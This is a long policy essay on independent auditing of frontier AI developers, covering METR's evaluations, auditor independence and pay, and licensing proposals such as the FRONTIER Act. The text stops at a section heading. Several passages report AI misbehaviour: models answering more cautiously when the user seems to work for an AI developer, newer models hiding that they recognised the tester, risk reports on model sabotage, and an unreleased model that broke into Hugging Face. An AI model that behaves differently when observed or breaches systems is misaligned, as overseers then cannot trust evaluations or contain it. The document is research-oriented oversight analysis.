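Much of this example would fit into a compliance review, in which an outsider checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect such reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge the expense, the risk of leaks, and the damage a bad result could do to a company's reputation. A developer could start with a minimal review and move towards a comprehensive one, with more sources of information and more of the results published.

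An external audit is attractive mainly because the reviewer can start before experts agree on how much biological risk is acceptable. The reviewer checks whether the developer kept to the threshold it had already chosen.

How useful a reviewer would be depends on the framework. A reviewer could have settled the xAI case quickly, because the company had set a numerical limit on lying. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer could have ruled before the release on what OpenAI's ambiguous wording required. But a reviewer would have found nothing wrong when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, since the company changed the rule openly. A rule that a company "may consider" doing something is also almost impossible to break.

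### What outside reviewers saw in 2025 and 2026

METR has published more of this work than most evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not involved. METR accepts no payment for the evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

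For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025 and published its report six days later. The public version left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some background to the interim report. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

Reviewing a developer's own risk assessment requires more than testing its model. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the full and redacted drafts of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, read internal documents and interviewed staff to check Anthropic's claim that the risk of the models sabotaging the company's work was very low but not negligible. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review, which is the main weakness of an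 audit at AAL-1.

In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, but in May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR saw some of the private evidence behind the report but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public version.

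In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could cause serious harm, whether they might try, and whether anyone would stop them. The assessment window lasted four weeks. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use. METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise.

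### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest assessment of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October. The team studied private performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

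METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Even with good access, the auditors could not measure the acceleration precisely. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

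The external reviewers learned something that the public could not have learned from Anthropic's August risk report. The public report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain and called it "plausible" that the acceleration exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

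The public has to take much of an audit's reasoning on trust when the developer redacts the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which ones mattered.

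Anthropic had announced narrower redaction rights in October, when the assessment was nearly over. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their publications and can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

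Working beside employees for months helps auditors understand a company, but it may also make them reluctant to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank regulators accept the same risk when they place examiners inside the largest banks, because examiners who only visited would miss too much.

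OpenAI followed in November, agreeing to a first phase of work with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

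By the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues had found a small but growing number of projects in which developers also let government institutes see a model's reasoning or internal documents. None of these engagements by METR or the institutes was a full audit of a company. METR's work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of private records, but it covered only one question about one kind of risk.

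### The Frontier Model Forum's case for selective assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, wants outside assessments only "where appropriate". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outsiders can check a company's results and supply skills and staff it lacks. A limited check of the company's own tests might be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but independent tests might also be needed if the model is close to one or has a new kind of safeguard.

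The Forum has practical reasons for leaving the timing and depth of outside assessments to developers. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside organisations can test them rigorously and securely, and repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. If every minor update needed an outside assessment, the few qualified assessors would have less time for the most dangerous models.

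The developer decides which models are close to a threshold, and outsiders may most need to check that judgement. A company that wrongly believes its model can provide little information about weapons has no reason to invite a biologist to test it. Brundage and colleagues also worry that selective participation would put careful companies at a disadvantage, since they would pay for audits while the least careful ones went unexamined. Requiring a basic audit of every frontier developer, and deeper audits where the risk is higher, would keep most of the Forum's flexibility.

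### Technical objections and the replies to them

Weak tests are a problem for auditors as well as developers. A model may do well in a hacking competition because it is good at puzzles, and a biological test may be so difficult that a dangerous model still fails it. The Forum proposes that outsiders review the design of a test before anyone runs it. This review would not catch mistakes in running the test, such as scoring errors, but repeating the test might. Doing both catches more errors than either alone, but neither can supply a good measure that researchers have not yet invented.

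Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI developers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the problem harder to detect.

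Chiodo proposes sampling a model's ordinary work, where nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied in Krywko's article that this would not help people anticipate new problems. Auditors with access to a model's internal activity could look there for signs that it was holding back, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues include such access at AAL-2. Steinhardt admits the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

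Critics also point out that AI systems change faster than auditors can work. Expiry conditions and automatic monitoring would partly address this, because readers would know when a finding no longer applied. But there is no agreement on how large a change should cancel a finding. Findings would expire within a week if every small adjustment counted, but a company could remove a filter without triggering a review if only a new model counted.

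Auditors could leak a developer's secrets or become a target for thieves. Companies already manage this risk during mergers by showing sensitive files to a small team that takes no part in competitive decisions. METR sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts the most sensitive facts about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested a system that lets an evaluator examine a model without seeing its secrets and hides the evaluator's questions from the company. So far it has worked only on small models that are not in commercial use.

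## Auditor independence: who pays, who chooses and who checks

Suppose an auditor has every log it asked for and finds that a developer skipped its biological weapons test for one model. The developer chose this auditor, pays its fee and will decide next year whether to hire it again. If the auditor reports the missing test, it could lose its largest client. Private audits usually use this arrangement, known as auditee-pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market that worked differently.

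A contract can fix the fee in advance so it does not depend on the findings. AEF-1, the first standard for frontier AI evaluators, calls for this. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favorable report.

### When honesty pays

A simple condition with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Say that a harsh report would lose the auditor future profit F. A false report would keep that profit, but there is a probability q that someone exposes it, which would cost the auditor L in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. The expected cost of lying is q times L, so honesty pays when

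qL > F

If F is $20 million, L must exceed $400 million when the chance of exposure is 5%, but only $50 million when the chance is 40%.

Few AI evaluators have close to $400 million to lose. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Once a fine exceeds what such a small organisation has, increasing it adds no deterrence. It is more practical to raise the chance that misconduct is exposed, or to reduce what the auditor gains by pleasing the client.

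The condition assumes that one harsh report is certain to lose the client, and it leaves out conscience, professional pride and unconscious bias. An auditor who likes the client's staff may accept a weak explanation without considering the odds of exposure.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix the problem of companies paying their own auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

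Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. These audits took place under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

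Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
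- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, ordinary auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

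Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Some cheating continued, as auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

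About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

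The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest audits reduced pollution at plants that risked these penalties.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses as a package, so the trial cannot separate their effects. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not randomise who got bonuses within that group, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

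Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and continue to invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low, an assigned auditor could not afford to take the measurements. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

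### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) conclude that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. In 2001 Andersen took one of its accounting specialists, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

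This was a terrible bet for Andersen as a whole. Enron's fees made up well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and the scandal destroyed the firm within a year. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice after staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

Andersen had a lot to lose, but that did not keep it honest. Its staff may have thought exposure was unlikely. The partners who ran the Enron account also had different incentives from the firm as a whole, because their careers depended on keeping that client, while everyone at the firm shared the loss. An AI auditor with hundreds of clients could have the same problem if one of its teams works mainly for a single developer.

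Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### New York's missing hiring audits

Few employers appear to publish the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and publish the report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires in job listings.

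The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, and an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no covered software from one that is ignoring the law. An employer that received an embarrassing audit could also decide that it had never needed one and withhold it, so the published audits may be more favorable than the full set.

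The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An auditor's independence makes no difference when nobody commissions an audit.

Frontier AI laws are less exposed to this problem because a regulator can check a company's revenue more easily than its use of hiring software. But developers could use similar discretion to keep a model out of an audit's scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

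### What AI evaluators depend on

AI evaluators currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs. It discloses the funding, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and publishes its own report when it can do so safely.

METR refuses payment from frontier developers and donations from their employees. Its earlier policy was less strict. Barnes, its founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to employee donations as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

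METR still depends on developers for free access to their models. For an organisation like METR, F in the condition above is the chance to examine the next model. In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR let each company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced this rule and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this open about the pressure on them.

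Donations bring other ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, are deeply entangled with the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move back and forth. Some of the overlaps are easy to find:

- Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and FAR.AI, a research group that tests safeguards, as METR's list of donors and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) show.
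- Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, supports FAR.AI and AVERI, the institute that Brundage set up to promote frontier AI auditing.
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given money to METR and AVERI.

AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former non-executive staff of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI calls itself a think tank and expects other firms to do most of the audits.

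Most donors, unlike clients, gain nothing when a particular developer passes an audit, but a donor with shares in that developer does. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 allows donors to hold such stakes without disclosing them.

Shared donors could also bias evaluators towards the dangers those donors worry about most. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI catastrophes. An evaluator could be both too friendly with developers and too alarmed by their products. Funders with a wider range of views would help with both problems.

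### Changing who pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, $10 million might buy up to ten audits at the second of their four assurance levels, so money would not be the main obstacle.

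Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to help start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its assessment could threaten to stop paying, which would put pressure on the fund instead of the auditor. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require a law.

Insurers are another possible payer. They lose money when a customer causes harm, so they want to know how risky the customer is. Koivula and Tlaie describe a German precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection system.

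Insurers could learn what made boilers dangerous because boilers exploded often, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Insurers also limit how much they pay out. An insurer that capped a policy at $500 million would lose the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a catastrophe a thousand times worse, so it would have little financial reason to fund checks aimed at preventing the catastrophe. It might also refuse to cover AI risks at all. Developers have little reason to buy much cover unless the law makes them liable for the harm they cause.

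Insurance money, too, could come from inside the existing circle. The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, is one of AVERI's funders. Brundage and colleagues list Rajiv Dattani as a co-author from that insurer, and Bak-Coleman reports that Dattani sits on METR's board. Developers would also choose their insurers and could look for one that asked fewer questions.

Buyers, rather than developers, could pay for audits. Hand's *Test AI, Against What?* describes how Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, sends shoppers to buy its test cars at full retail price. The dealer usually learns afterwards who they were. The same method works for publicly sold chatbots, but not for a developer's internal logs or unreleased models, which aren't for sale.

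Large customers can bargain for more. Several banks could share the cost of one audit of an AI supplier, which the financial industry calls a pooled audit. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the AI Underwriting Company argued that banks without the necessary skills should bring in qualified outsiders to assess high-risk uses of AI.

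A bank mostly wants to know whether a model will leak customers' data or make expensive mistakes. It has little reason to pay for testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since its own share of the harm would be tiny. Governments are the exception, because they buy AI and also have to deal with the wider damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence.

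### Changing who chooses

If a regulator assigned auditors, a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms available in its first year, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations evaluating frontier AI for safety, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff between them doing this work. If only two teams could run a serious biological weapons test, each would know it was likely to audit the same developer again.

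A regulator might also assign a team that lacked the right skills or worked for a competitor. It could avoid some of these mistakes by letting developers object to an auditor for stated reasons. A government might use the power to exclude auditors whose views it disliked, which is a real danger given the dispute over effective altruism. Choosing auditors at random from a published list of qualified ones would make this exclusion harder, though whoever writes the list could still leave auditors off it.

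Rotation limits how much an auditor can earn from one client. An auditor that makes $4 million a year from a developer stands to earn $20 million with five years of work left, but only $4 million with one year left. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss from exposure needed to keep the auditor honest falls from $400 million to $80 million.

That calculation leaves out the auditor's other clients. Gujarat had a three-year limit under the old rules, and auditors still lied, probably because a reputation for leniency helped them win work from other plants. Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a company. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to study a single question, and a new auditor would have to learn the company's systems first. For complicated work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

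American accounting has a compromise that would suit AI better, in which the lead partner on a company's audit must change every five years but the firm can stay. After Enron, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

Limits on income from any one client are also hard to apply. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. An auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and there are only about half a dozen leading American developers, so a specialist in frontier AI would probably exceed the limit. A large accounting firm would easily stay below it, but that wouldn't guarantee independence, since Andersen would also have met the limit while auditing Enron.

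### When auditors come from the developers

An individual auditor may care more about a future job than about their employer's next contract. Bak-Coleman imagines a developer offering an evaluator four times their salary midway through an evaluation. AEF-1's employment check does not cover pending job offers, recent jobs or past consulting.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which people may not move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want it to apply in both directions. But many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so at a developer, and a long ban would keep them out of auditing when their skills are most needed. Some also own shares in their former employer that they cannot sell quickly because the company is not publicly traded.

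Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company's recent employees could work on its audit as subcontractors, answering narrow technical questions. The lead auditor would own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs. A subcontractor could still do all the substantive work under the lead auditor's name, so the lead auditor might also have to sign the findings personally.

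Restricting where auditors go next would exclude less expertise than restricting where they came from. An auditor who agreed not to join a developer for a year after auditing it could keep working in the meantime, while a ban on recent employees would shut out skilled people immediately. A waiting period would still make recruitment harder. Barnes wrote that soaring pay at AI companies already constrained METR's hiring, and audit organizations might have to offer more money to people giving up a chance to earn it elsewhere.

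### Back-checks on AI auditors

Back-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because the second team repeats only a sample of the work. A government institute could rerun a fifth of an auditor's biological weapons questions on the same version of the model. The developer would have to keep a copy of that version, with its settings and logs, and trust another outside group with confidential information.

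Without such checks, a false audit of an AI developer could go unnoticed for years, because neglecting a test for biological risks, unlike polluting a river, usually has no visible effect.

Gujarat's accuracy bonuses would be riskier to copy. Chimney readings should be similar whichever team takes them, but two teams testing the same model may get very different results because one is better at drawing out its capabilities. If auditors earned more for matching the back-checkers, a team that found a real danger might lose its bonus. It would be safer to make the teams explain any large difference, and to reward an auditor who found something the back-checkers missed.

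Back-checks are also more likely to catch an auditor who lies repeatedly than one who lies once. If a second team repeats a random 20% of an auditor's results, it has a 20% chance of catching one false result, but about a 67% chance of catching at least one of five. With $20 million at stake, the loss needed to keep the auditor honest would be $100 million for one false result and about $30 million for five. A developer with one dangerous model may need only one false result, so the second team should always repeat the tests that decided whether a model could go on sale, and choose the rest at random.

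## Who certifies developers and who licenses the auditors

Back-checks can expose a careless auditor, but someone has to decide who is qualified to do the audit and who is qualified to repeat it. Most of the United States has no rule about this for AI, so a developer there could hire a consultant with no biologists on staff to review its test for biological weapons risks.

Older industries certify companies through a chain of approval. A certifier checks a company against a standard, an accreditor approves the certifier, and a government may back the accreditor. EU law makes each member state appoint a single national accreditor. In the United States, the main accreditor for management standards is a private body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Its standing comes mostly from accreditors in other countries, which review its work and recognise the certifiers it approves.

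Accreditation keeps out firms that sell certificates without doing the work. Accreditors read certifiers' files and watch some of their audits, but they don't check the client again, so a gap in the standard goes uncorrected at every later step.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

The best-known certificate for AI companies shows that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires a policy, people responsible for it, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on the public, internal audits, and a way of fixing any problems found. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave some out if it explains why. The certifier reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year.

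A certifier could ask for a developer's procedure for assessing biological risk and for evidence that staff followed it. The certifier would not normally test the model's answers about pathogens. The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give, so two developers with very different tolerance for risk could both hold the certificate.

The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all announced certificates by mid-2025. Schellman, an American audit firm approved by the ANSI board, issued Anthropic's. Amazon's first certificate covered four cloud services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Microsoft's covered products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Customers can learn very little from a commercial service's certificate about an unreleased research model like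 the one that broke into Hugging Face.

A company can seriously abuse a certificate for its management. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding European approval for its quality system. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and the company hid the silicone. French officials discovered it in 2010. An AI developer could deceive a certifier more easily, since it would only have to hide some files.

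### How the United States inspects its financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees financial auditors in the United States, reviews the audits themselves. Accounting firms must register with the board before they can audit a listed company. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and examine whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

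In 2024, inspectors from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found that auditors had too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can reach the right answer without doing enough work, and inspectors favor audits where problems are more likely, so these figures don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. Still, these firms were registered and knew they might be inspected, and the board had existed for more than 20 years, so there is little reason to expect the first licensed AI auditors to do better.

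Inspection does seem to improve audits. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that let the board's inspectors in with auditors in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls.

Inspectors need protection from the firms they inspect. In 2017 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, dismissed several partners after learning that the firm had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a board employee who later joined KPMG. The board also depends on political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate.

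Raji, Xu and colleagues suggested a similar oversight board for AI auditors in 2022, and Brundage and colleagues also look to the PCAOB as a model. An inspector from such a board could review an auditor's file on a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, and ask how the auditor knew that the tested model was the one on sale.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes giving private firms more of the regulator's job. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government measured their results and withdrew licences from those that failed. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time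 and later co-founded Anthropic.

For self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum accident rate and let private regulators decide whether to use simulations, road tests or something else. If cars under one regulator crashed too often, the government would see it in the accident figures.

The private regulators in later bills are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Freedman and Hadfield argue that licensing them would create a new field of work outside the AI companies and attract engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers, who currently have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic risk. They think METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise needed. Hadfield helped invent this regulatory model, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes it.

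### California and Virginia start with standards and registers

Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois ordered the audits, while California and Virginia worked on the supply of auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the California and Virginia measures:

- California's SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to bring together working groups, which will develop standards and procedures for IVOs.
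- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or carry out an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

The work is still at an early stage. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws and testified for the California bills, says the only widely recognised American framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. It says the states are using that framework as a starting point.

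With a register, the public can see who the auditors are and the state can remove them from the list. Being listed shows that an auditor can test a model for biological weapons risks only if the state makes that a condition of joining. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have gone further by letting a developer certified by a state-approved private body use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits, which would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers.

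### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed plan for licensing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences and would have 180 days to write the rules.

The July text would require two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. The higher thresholds would probably cover about half a dozen American companies.

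An applicant for a licence would submit a plan covering its tests, the qualifications of its staff, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on particular dangers. For example, biologists might review the plan for testing biological risks.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a developer to get a finding softened before officials saw it. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The developer would have to answer each recommendation, but the bill itself would not oblige it to make the recommended change. If the IVO found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have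 to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could halt work on the model or its release.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It strayed from the plan badly enough to impair its work.
- It was no longer sufficiently independent of the industry.
- Models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. An IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had not carried it out.
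- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It had broken its other duties under the bill.

Compared with the older systems, the July text leaves more of the standard to the firm doing the checking.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | US financial audit | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | International committees | Accounting and auditing boards | Congress sets a general test, officials set minimum requirements, and each IVO proposes its own methods |
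| Who checks the company | A certifier | An accounting firm | An IVO |
| Who approves the checker | An accreditor | The PCAOB | The Under Secretary |
| How the approver checks its work | Reads files and watches some audits | Inspects selected audits on a regular schedule | Reads its reports and can order a further assessment |

The general test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model could speed up drug research but has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether it passes, because nobody knows the size of the benefit or the probability of the epidemic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, objected that the July text left the developer to make this judgement first, despite its strong incentive to release the model.

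In the opinion article *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. For example, an IVO that arrives in June cannot easily reconstruct what a manager knew in February. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes frontier AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, although AVERI still wanted changes.

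### OpenAI's support and the later revision

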